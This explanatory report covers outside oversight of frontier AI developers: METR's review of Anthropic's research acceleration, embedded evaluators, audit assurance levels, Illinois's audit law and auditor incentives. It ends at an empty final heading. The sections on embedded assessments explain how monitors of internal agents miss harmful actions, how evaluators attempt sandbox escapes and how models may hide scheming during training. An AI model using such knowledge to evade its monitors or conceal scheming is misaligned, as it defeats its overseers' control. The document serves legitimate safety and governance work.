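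Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the review. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, ranges from internal surveys to the amount of computing power used in training. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication.

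| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Subject | Whether internal agents could start and sustain a rogue deployment | How much AI is accelerating AI research |
| Non-public material | Best internal models with raw reasoning; information on use, monitoring and progress | Scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, about 15 interviews |
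| Company's control over the public text | Could withhold its own non-public facts but not block the report | Could redact any non-public information |
| Redactions that METR flagged | Those it judged highly relevant | All those important to its conclusions |
| Main conclusion | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

METR became more open about redactions in the second exercise, but readers got less of the important evidence. In the first report, METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In the second, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The data were more detailed this time and therefore more valuable to competitors.

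METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It estimated 1.9 times on Anthropic's index, but Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, making later growth look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

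METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. That would put AI's contribution at slightly less than a doubling. If the pace of progress had gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on whether it counts all the acceleration or only the part due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

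In interviews and informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The gap between 12 and 2 suggests that METR was right to distrust the staff survey in the February report, although it could also arise because people can speed up many of their own tasks without speeding up the whole company as much.

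### Secrets that are also evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

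This is a difficult case for Redwood Research's redaction policy, which would let companies remove secrets that have little to do with risk, because Anthropic's secrets were themselves evidence of the risk. A technique that greatly speeds up AI research is valuable to a competitor, but the public needs to know how well it works to judge how soon more dangerous models will arrive. The main protection left in the policy is that reports must flag important redactions. METR did this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but according to Rodriguez, METR admits that they have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

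McCandlish's worry that the details would help other developers is a serious reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to withhold them from everyone except METR. Redwood Research has suggested letting several outside groups, chosen by published criteria and able to keep secrets, review a mostly unredacted report. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full text. Either approach would let someone else test METR's judgment without giving competitors the method. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that analysis won't be an independent check on METR's judgment unless outsiders can see the evidence behind it too.

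## Evaluators working inside the developer

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating because its staff spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data. In this arrangement, usually called an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer, normally in its offices and on its computers, with access close to that of an employee doing similar work. Evaluators can test how a model handles a task through an API, but embedded evaluators can also find out what the company's own agents are allowed to do, what monitors them, and whether anyone reads the alarms.

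*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains how evaluators could work inside a developer. Five of its eight authors belong to GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The paper discusses seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to tell about a serious problem.

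Other industries have long had outside inspectors on site. US slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners keep a permanent presence at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Companies can evidently function under this arrangement, but Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how many accidents or bank failures the inspectors prevented. These inspectors also have legal authority, while AI companies invite their evaluators and negotiate the terms.

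### What they would examine

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover at least how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. All three concern the company's own use of AI, which evaluators can hardly assess by testing the finished model from outside.

Monitoring relies largely on automated systems that read what agents do and flag anything suspicious. Running the strongest monitors on everything is expensive, so developers often use cheaper ones for most activity and keep the strongest for riskier work. Evaluators would check coverage by sending agent activity through the live system to see whether a monitor picks it up. They would also try to get harmful behaviour past the monitors, count false alarms, and track what happens to flags, since a correct alarm is no use if a later filter discards it or nobody reads it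 in time to prevent harm.

Having one team that can test the whole monitoring process matters because failures at each stage compound. In a hypothetical company, monitors cover 95% of agent activity and flag 80% of the harmful actions they see, and staff review 70% of those flags in time. If the three rates are independent, the company stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%, of harmful actions. The company could truthfully report the 80% in a system card and lead readers to greatly overestimate how many harmful actions it stops.

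If monitoring fails, the company has to rely on restrictions on what its models can do. Evaluators could instruct capable models to try to break out of the company's actual sandboxes, and measure how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. They could also check whether agents can get passwords, computing power or data that their tasks don't require, and how the company decides to give an agent more permissions.

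For alignment, the main advantage is access to checkpoints from the middle of training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of outputs that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also cite Apollo Research's warning that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and later learn to hide them or phrase them innocently. An evaluator who saw only the released version would then miss those signs.

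Apollo Research suggests that developers begin by running tests supplied by evaluators on their own checkpoints, in parallel with training, so that no release has to wait. Later, evaluators could inspect a random sample of the training environments (the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns). Developers might accept this because they mainly worry about losing this material in bulk. It is harder to determine whether today's alignment methods will still work on stronger models. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators test new alignment methods themselves and ask the company's researchers how reliable they expect current methods to be in three, six and twelve months.

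### How they would gather information

Evaluators can test systems, question people and read documents, and Charnock and colleagues think most assessments need all three. Staff can tell evaluators things that nobody has written down. Evaluators can learn from meetings whether managers follow the written procedure when they decide to use a model. Incident logs record how the safeguards performed against real misbehaviour, which helps evaluators decide what to attack and whom to interview.

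Each source can mislead, too. Employees may choose their words carefully when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to a channel the evaluator can't see. Documents may describe a safeguard that staff routinely bypass. Tests on live systems are harder to fake, but they can set off false alerts and disrupt work unless the company labels the evaluators' activity.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as staff who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would grant requests for more information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would tell the evaluators that reason. Evaluators can't list in advance everything they will need, so a team that finds an unexpected gap in its second week should not have to renegotiate the contract to investigate it.

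### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Giving evaluators more access can be safer for the developer than giving them less, if they use it on the company's premises. Remote testing often requires credentials that work over the internet, and stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public-facing systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. On site, the company can supply the laptops, log what evaluators do and stop them from taking copies away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work under similar rules, in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems.

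Charnock and colleagues also claim that evaluators can compare what managers tell them with what they see, and can find weaknesses before an incident exposes them. If an incident does happen, they argue, the contracts are already in place and the investigators know the systems.

Developers' main fear is that their secrets will leak. Evaluators in an office overhear conversations, and staff may tell them more over lunch than they would in a formal interview. Charnock and colleagues reply that an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, because the evaluator could agree to wait before joining a competitor, while an employee may be able to join one straight away. The closest precedent they cite is a rule that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. It doesn't quite fit, because it is meant to keep examiners honest, and AI companies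 would need a rule that also covers jobs with their rivals.

An assessment can also create legal trouble. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that lets evaluators document its failures could face the same demand, so voluntary assessments could penalise the companies that agree to them, since those that refuse have no such record to hand over. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle court demands, but accept that developers will mostly have to bear this risk because assessments are meant to find problems.

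Staffing may be a greater burden for evaluators than for developers. Placing six evaluators permanently at each of the four companies in METR's early 2026 risk assessment would take 24 people, plus cover for leave and rotation between companies. Few organisations can do this work, and the same staff also test models before release. Money may be less of an obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

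Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the costs. They base this judgment on a few short engagements and on practice elsewhere, and nobody has yet measured the benefits or the costs.

### How long to stay

A fixed stay is the easiest to plan, but it ends on the agreed date even if the evaluators have just found something. A flexible stay lasts until they have answered their questions, so it needs a stopping rule to keep it from going on too long. For instance, METR and Redwood Research's inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach grew from two days on site to six.

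Both kinds leave gaps between visits, so the parties have to decide what triggers the next one. If the developer decides, it may invite evaluators when it expects good results. A regular schedule removes that choice but gives staff time to prepare. A visit after an incident comes when scrutiny is most useful, though the evaluators may depend on the company to tell them about it. Unannounced visits, which are standard in food inspection and nuclear safeguards, show how a company works on an ordinary day. They are awkward at an AI developer, where visitors may need vetting, laptops and supervision.

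Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Evaluators would learn the systems once, see changes as they happen and check whether repairs keep working. Where continuous assessment isn't possible yet, Charnock and colleagues would accept repeated visits of flexible length as an interim arrangement, though they don't consider the two equivalent.

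They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The company would publish a response, with a timetable and its reasons for rejecting any advice. Even a quarterly report could easily describe models that staff had already stopped using.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a company may come to see things as it does, because they share an office with the people they are assessing and need their cooperation every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators and having coworkers based outside the company periodically review their findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

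### Two three-week pilots

METR (2026) described the first exercise of this kind in March 2026. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic fixed before METR published its account. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

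Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic. Some of Rein's colleagues at METR received only a redacted version, which makes it harder for them to check the conclusions. The public at first got a short post, and METR published more of the findings in May in its report on four companies.

METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They too found new weaknesses in internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

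OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers of the summary can't tell whether something important is missing. The evaluators expected future assessments to be more transparent.

The pilots are good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find problems a developer doesn't know about, since only one or two people did so in each pilot. They are weaker evidence that the evaluators have to be outsiders, because neither pilot tested how much an internal team would have found with the same three weeks and the same instructions. Using an outside team did make it possible for the public to hear about the results, though OpenAI's pilot led to little public detail.

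Findings can also go out of date quickly. In the OpenAI pilot, the researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. When the summary became public, the version it described was at least three months old.

### From the September promises to signed terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a review team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information and other parties' secrets, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.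 Charnock and colleagues record general support, but not a commitment, from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

Negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing for their trade secrets. One source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access and placed only METR in the highest. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed in November. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

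| Arrangement | Access | Approval to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | What a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Not needed | Anthropic can redact; evaluators can challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people with laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Not needed | Only in narrow, predefined categories; METR can say whether it thinks they were justified |
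| OpenAI and Transluce | A few models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents | Not needed, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The length of the stay differs as well. Transluce has six weeks from early December, whereas Amodei promised ongoing access.

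CNA reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and that Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

METR's October terms come close to what Amodei promised, but they exclude details of model architecture. In early 2026, METR relied on those details to rule out long reasoning that a model doesn't write out. If a later model works differently, METR may have to rely on whatever Anthropic chooses to tell it.

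### How close OpenAI's terms come to employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to what Altman called "employee-like" access. It will see selected tests rather than whatever it finds relevant, and although it can ask for more, OpenAI decides whether to provide it. thezvi made a similar point in a headline that said OpenAI "somewhat" embeds good evaluators.

The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which helps explain OpenAI's caution. The agreement is also a pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before. But inexperience would be a poor reason to keep the same limits in 2027, because by then METR's staff will have worked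 at Anthropic for months with wider access.

Some of Transluce's terms are better than those of the summer pilot. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions. In the pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently reveal even the redactions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the main argument for putting evaluators inside a company is that its staff use models the public never sees. Transluce will examine at least one of these models, and the public will learn nothing specific about it. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users far more often than released ones, it could not include the result in its report.

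### Independence and redactions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard, has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payment that depends on their findings.

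Transluce appears to meet the financial conditions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, devices and a workspace. But Transluce can't publish results on some of the models it tests, so its claim to "full" editorial control is too strong. OpenAI must also approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable as a security check, but it would be a problem if OpenAI used it to exclude a critic.

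Both companies also choose which organisations to invite, and CNA reports that this worries some experts, whom it does not name. Evaluators would still depend on the companies for invitations even if they had full control over the text.

The wording matters most for redactions. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI's right to request the removal of "non-public information" could cover most of the evidence in the report. Anthropic's categories are narrower but may not produce a very different result. Anthropic justified its redactions in METR's report on research acceleration partly by commercial sensitivity, which Amodei's list also allows, so much of the same evidence might have been redacted under either rule.

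Anthropic's terms add a right for METR to object to redactions in public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, provided that it doesn't reveal the content. Readers would still have to take METR's word, but if a company abused its right to redact, a named evaluator that had seen the missing text could at least say so publicly.

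Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer promise in the contract not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope. The contract should preserve any right evaluators have to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement could discourage them from raising the findings that most need attention.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. An engineer may well tell an outsider that a safeguard rarely works, but only if no manager is present.

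According to Infobae, Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on the excluded subjects. This general permission means staff don't need to ask about each conversation. Transluce lists the models, tests, transcripts and documents it will see, but its published terms don't mention interviews with OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes that omission more important. The researchers warned that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak, while OpenAI maintains that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Written permission like Anthropic's would help embedded assessments under either account. Staff who fear retaliation will avoid evaluators, and even if OpenAI is only enforcing its rules, staff need to know exactly what they may tell an evaluator,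 because they could be fired for a mistake.

### Whom to tell about a serious finding

Publication is too slow for some problems. METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure to follow if the company declined to fix a weakness. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body. Evaluators could also take the most serious cases to a government once there are channels for doing so.

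Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on what it learns. The agreement, as Transluce describes it, includes no way to escalate to a regulator.

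### Reports so far

METR's assessment of research acceleration is the main public result of its longer stay at Anthropic, but it did not cover whether monitoring has improved since Rein's visit. METR's list of updates on 23 November included its October account of the OpenAI pilot and two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but no second test of agent monitoring at either company. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI run into January 2027, so its report is unlikely to appear before then.

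## Independent audits, and who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor examines non-public evidence and gives an opinion on whether a company's claims or practices meet a stated standard. Evaluators working inside a developer can report what they find, but they have no agreed standard for what the company should have been doing. If they find that the company's monitors miss a fifth of harmful actions, readers have to decide for themselves whether that counts as a failure.

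An evaluation produces a result, such as Mythos 5.1's score of 0.81 on a virology task. An auditor would check whether Anthropic ran the task as described, on the model it later released, and then applied the safeguards its policy requires for that result. Auditors may run their own evaluations to do this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company says about itself and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

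### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company promises in its published policy that staff will not use a new model widely until it has passed the company's alignment tests and a named executive has approved it. Over a year, 40 versions of its models go into wide use.

The auditor first decides what the promise means, for example how many users count as "wide" use. It then asks for a list of all versions, the test results, the signed approvals and the logs that show when staff first had access. It compares the dates, repeats some tests to see whether the scores match, and asks engineers what happens when a deadline is close.

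Suppose staff started using four of the 40 versions before the executive had approved them. An auditor who examines ten versions at random has about a 30% chance of missing all four. Comparing the dates for all 40 would catch them, but only if the list is complete. To look for a version that the company left off the list, the auditor needs records the safety team doesn't control, such as how much computing power each project used.

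The opinion might be that the company kept its promise in 36 cases out of 40. The company can correct factual errors before publication, but it should have no influence over the conclusion. If it had refused without good reason to hand over the access logs, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version that sets out the scope, conclusions and reasoning. The opinion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for instance if the company replaced its approval procedure.

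A clean opinion in this case would mean that the company did what it promised, but not that the alignment tests were good, unless the standard also covered their quality.

### Auditing a company rather than a model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may check the public product but not a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software splits the job into many small tasks. A well-defended API offers little protection if thieves can copy the weights from a research server.

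Auditors would therefore look at a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. A company that can't account for its computing power may be hiding a training run or may have lost track of its own work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor examines and how much it takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a particular audit deserves. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

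| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions through an API, with raw reasoning; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to reveal; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
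| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
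| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but still assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3 it should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat, such as a government verifying another country's compliance with an agreement on AI.

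The level indicates confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-3 audit" might still benefit if customers mistake the number for a safety grade.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators can already do it and it provides better evidence than self-assessment, though some other industries would not call such a limited exercise an audit. They propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor at that level can find sloppy practice, policies that staff ignore, and test results the company has cherry-picked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, provided companies invested in ways to protect their secrets.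 They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

So they chose AAL-2 largely because it was feasible, and did not calculate that it would be enough. Misjudging a dangerous model could do great harm, and an AAL-2 auditor could miss the kind of hidden training run that most worries governments. The price is a weak reason to stop at AAL-2, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

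Recent work by outside evaluators only partly matches these levels. METR spent ten business days with Opus 5.5, which is at the short end of AAL-1, and eleven weeks at Anthropic, which resembles AAL-2, but it did not judge the company against a standard in either case.

The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-2, auditors would disclose their terms, avoid depending on one client for their income, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. AAL-3 is the first level at which someone other than the developer would have to pay them. A developer could therefore reach the near-term goal with an auditor that it chose and paid.

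### What Illinois requires

US rules and proposals differ on who faces an audit, what the auditor checks and who sees the result.

| Rule or proposal | Who is audited | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The law's requirements for a safety framework | The public, in a redacted form; state officials |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Nobody new; the bill would regulate auditors | Rules of conduct for AI auditors | The audited company; the public can see who has enrolled as an auditor |
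| California SB 813 (original 2025 text) | Developers that volunteer | Standards of a private body approved by the state | The private body, which would report to the state |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies that signed it | The companies' own controls | A committee of the company's board |

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer that meets these thresholds later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

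The statute, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks. That section lists the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, protection of model weights, and risks from internal use. The company supplies most of the content, so an auditor could find that a company complies fully with a lenient framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the internal controls the company uses to stay compliant, which might at least reveal that nobody enforces the framework.

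The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Evaluators whom a developer invites have to negotiate for such material.

The public sees only a summary and a redacted report, which the developer publishes within 30 days, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. Legal summaries differ on what the state receives. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, while Hunton says these officials receive reports that the company has summarised and redacted. This matters because officials with the full text could check whether a redaction had hidden a serious failure. The law also exempts some information from freedom of information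 requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so journalists might not be able to get the redacted material from the state.

Illinois's rules are weaker on who controls the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions screening for conflicts of interest. But the developer hires the auditor and needs a new audit every year, and a ban on owning shares in the developer doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to win the next contract.

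### California's bills and the White House Accord

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July 2026. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. It would not require frontier developers to be audited, but the state could use the register to keep track of auditors if another law required audits.

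Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original form, would let the state approve private bodies that set standards and certify developers against them. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to seek it from the most lenient body. The plan would work only if the state withdrew approval from bodies that competed by being lenient.

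The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces its four promises: each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

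A company could meet the third promise with an evaluator that applies no outside standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four promises commits the companies to publishing them. An accord like this may leave directors better informed, but it gives regulators and the public no new right to information.

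### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Illinois has adopted the usual arrangement in financial auditing, where a company hires and pays the firm that checks its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron on these terms. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that overstated Enron's profits by nearly $600 million from 1997 onward. Enron admitted the overstatement weeks before it went bankrupt in December 2001.

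Andersen's staff had also shredded documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business. One case cannot prove that the fees made Andersen lenient, but this one weakens the argument that an auditor will be strict to protect a valuable reputation, since few firms had more reputation to lose.

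Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the act gave a non-profit body the power to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. It also restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors at set intervals, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still pays. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

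They also cite two studies of credit rating agencies, which often charge the companies they rate. In the first, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. These are correlations, so something other than payment could explain part of them.

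### An experiment with factories in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues provide causal evidence from a two-year field experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

Under the existing safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and factories told the researchers that a favourable-looking report cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Collecting and analysing the samples cost more than that, so some auditors presumably made up the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely looked at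 them.

The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
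- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited this class of factory themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

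Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. An honest report put them at the most risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

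Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully for the factories the researchers had assigned to it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Earlier researchers had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat result gives more reason for hope, at least about auditors who know their reports are inaccurate.

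Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings would let an auditor take both the fee and a bribe. Repeat readings would achieve little if factories could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would win business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

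### What carries over to AI

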